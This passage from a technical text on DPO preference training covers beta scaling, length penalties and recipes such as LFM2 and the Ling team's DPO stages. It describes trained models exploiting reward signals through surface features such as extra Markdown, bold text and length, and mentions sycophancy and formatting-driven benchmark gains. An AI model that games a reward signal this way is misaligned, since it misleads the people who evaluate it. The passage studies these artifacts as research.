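Lamparth and colleagues ran no DPO experiments, but their classification also applies to DPO. Earlier DPO experiments contain likely examples. In one, a strong R-DPO penalty shortened answers but increased Markdown use. In another, a length penalty on the labeller's scores led to denser bold text. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on such remedies and found none with enough evidence to certify a success. They recommend that researchers report at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained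 policy's answers, and test each remedy with two or more reference models.

### Betas in published recipes

Betas in published recipes range from about 0.01 to 5 or more, partly because the numbers have different units. Some losses add up log-ratios over an answer's tokens and others average them. Im and colleagues tuned both kinds on the same data and selected these values:

| Model | Beta for DPO, with sums | Beta for N-DPO, with averages |
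|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.03 | 3.0 |

Dividing the beta of 3.0 by the number of tokens gives the equivalent ordinary beta, as with the beta of 5 in *Limite 1B*. When both answers have 300 tokens, the equivalent is 0.01.

No single factor converts beta between summed and averaged log-ratios when the answers differ in length. If the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, a beta of 3.0 on averages gives each token's log-ratio a weight of 0.0075 in the preferred answer and 0.015 in the rejected one. With sums, every token in both answers has the same weight. Switching to averages therefore changes which tokens influence the policy most, as well as the scale of beta.

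The values in the table may not be the best ones either. All three choices for DPO were the lowest in their search ranges, and two of the three for N-DPO were the highest.

Recipes for open models commonly average rewards over answer length. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, gives a general loss with two parts, both built from length-averaged rewards. One depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards and can require a minimum gap. The other depends on the rewards themselves and can help keep the answers' probabilities from drifting. This stage of LFM2's training also used a context of 1,024 tokens, which limits the length of the answers the model can learn from.

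Other recipes control artifacts through the choice of pairs. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from Ant Group's Ling team, describes two stages of DPO. In the first, an AI judge and a reward model chose pairs for helpfulness, relevance and harmlessness. The second concentrated on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. For questions with a definite answer, the team kept those that the model answered correctly perhaps 20% to 60% of the time, then used the answer the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. This gives a clear contrast, but if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with some surface feature, choosing the extremes will tend to exaggerate that feature in the pairs. The team also added a small term to the loss to stop preferred answers from losing probability.

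The Ling models' answers became less clear and less well organised during these stages, so the team added a round of DPO for formatting alone. Each pair contained the same reasoning in two formats, and a mask limited the loss to the formatting. Without the mask, DPO could have lowered the probability of good reasoning just because it appeared in the rejected answer. After this round, the score on questions from China's university entrance exam rose from 57.1 to 63.7, and scores on six other benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 3.0 points. These tests include formatting requirements, so the gains are partly due to the models giving answers in the expected form.

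The Ling team also tried a length-regularised version of DPO. It shortened answers but performed worse overall than ordinary DPO, especially in mathematics and coding. *Every FLOP Counts* gives no scores for this comparison. The team attributes the weaker results to the regularisation discouraging the long solutions that difficult problems often need.

A length penalty large enough to deter padding can be far too large for a proof. Suppose R-DPO subtracts a typical 0.01 points of reward per token. Adding 50 tokens of padding then lowers an answer's reward by only half a point, but a full proof that is 500 tokens longer than a bare answer loses 5 points relative to it. Labellers would have to prefer the proof by about 150 to 1 for the two answers to score equally.

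A length correction does not always have this effect. LD-DPO, which gives surplus tokens less weight instead of penalizing each one, raised the benchmark scores of Tian and colleagues' reasoning model. In *Olmo 3*, length control helped only after the later reinforcement learning, so a team that plans further training should compare length corrections at the end of all training.
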